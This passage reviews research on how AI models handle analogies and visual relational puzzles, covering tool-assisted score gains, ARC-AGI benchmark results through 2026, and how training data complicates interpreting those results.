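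Weaker models gained more when the researchers supplied a correct description that did not reveal the rule. On sequence-completion puzzles, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score rose from 38.3% to 66.7%. The gain could come from the better information in the description or from having that information in words.

OpenAI's o3 scored higher when it could run code that cropped, enlarged and rotated the images. Its average score rose from 55.8% to 82.7% on natural images and from 33.8% to 50.4% on drawings. The gains were largest on puzzles about rotation and three-dimensional objects, where the code could do part of the task. A model that scores low without such tools may therefore do better with them.

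### From text analogies to ARC-AGI

Researchers had earlier disputed whether language models could solve analogies or only seemed to because the problems were familiar. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did about as well as college students on several kinds of text analogy. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell objected in 2024 that the models did much worse when letter puzzles used a rearranged alphabet, while people still did well. Webb and colleagues replied that these puzzles also test counting along a list, and that GPT-4 could solve them when it could run code.

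Those models are now several generations old. The ARC-AGI tests are a harder test of whether models can handle unfamiliar problems, because each puzzle has its own rule and the competition keeps its final test puzzles hidden. According to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and at least two members of the public solved each puzzle in the later set, ARC-AGI-2.

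Machines have now reached similar scores. In December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 competition with 91.25% on hidden puzzles (EconoTimes, *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026). According to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), the previous year's winner had scored 24.03%, and four teams passed the 85% needed for the Grand Prize in 2026. The competition systems had to run on limited hardware without internet access. Commercial models had advanced sooner, and The Decoder described both puzzle sets as effectively saturated when ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026.

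ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that have no instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out what the goal is and how the objects interact. At first, the best models scored close to zero, with 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in another. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Faisal reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100%.

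In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it saves, while the other set-up preserves its earlier reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar change with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it kept its earlier reasoning. Some of the early failures therefore came from how the test was run.

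GPT-6 Astra also wrote the rules of the games as logical statements and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of objects and planning moves. Santoro and colleagues saw little sign of such invention in 2021. Astra's shorthand is a clear example, although it was only for the model's own use, so it involved no agreement with others.

These results are strong evidence that current models can apply relations to new problems. But ARC-AGI does not test sameness separately, since its tasks also require counting, planning, memory and knowledge of shapes, so a model that solves a coloured grid may still miss a small difference between two photographs.

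### The unknown contribution of training

The scores do not show where the ability came from. GPT-6 Astra could have succeeded because of attention, the amount and variety of its training data, language and code, or practice with written reasoning. Researchers testing the finished model cannot remove one of these factors and retrain the model to see its effect. Comparing models of different sizes does not isolate the effect of size either, because a company may also change the data or the training method. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which appear in Minegishi and colleagues' results, may differ in more than their number of weights.

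*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Several copies of an open language model write grid-transforming programs, test them on the examples, and pass them to another copy for revision. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices rather than to any single component. The system's performance also depends partly on ordinary code, which can compare two grid cells exactly.

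Experiments that change only one factor are more informative. Marsili and colleagues compared the same model before and after training on TWIN, which shows what that training added. The comparison does not show whether the model could have learned as much without its earlier training on captions and text.

Outsiders usually don't know what was in a commercial model's training data. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues adapted some of their drawings from public examinations, changing the shapes or layout but keeping the rules, and they cannot rule out that models had been trained on the originals. Most models still did worse on the drawings than on the newly written puzzles with natural images, so any familiarity did not guarantee success. A model cannot have memorised the answers to ARC-AGI's hidden puzzles, but it may have been trained on thousands of public puzzles of the same kind.

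Training data may also affect results on the relational match-to-sample task. Psychologists have published descriptions of the task for decades, and many of these descriptions treat the relational match as the more advanced choice. A model trained on them might choose the relational match partly because the test resembles what they describe. Changing the shapes and colours would not remove that influence. Researchers would have to train a model on text without those descriptions or use a task that nobody has written about.
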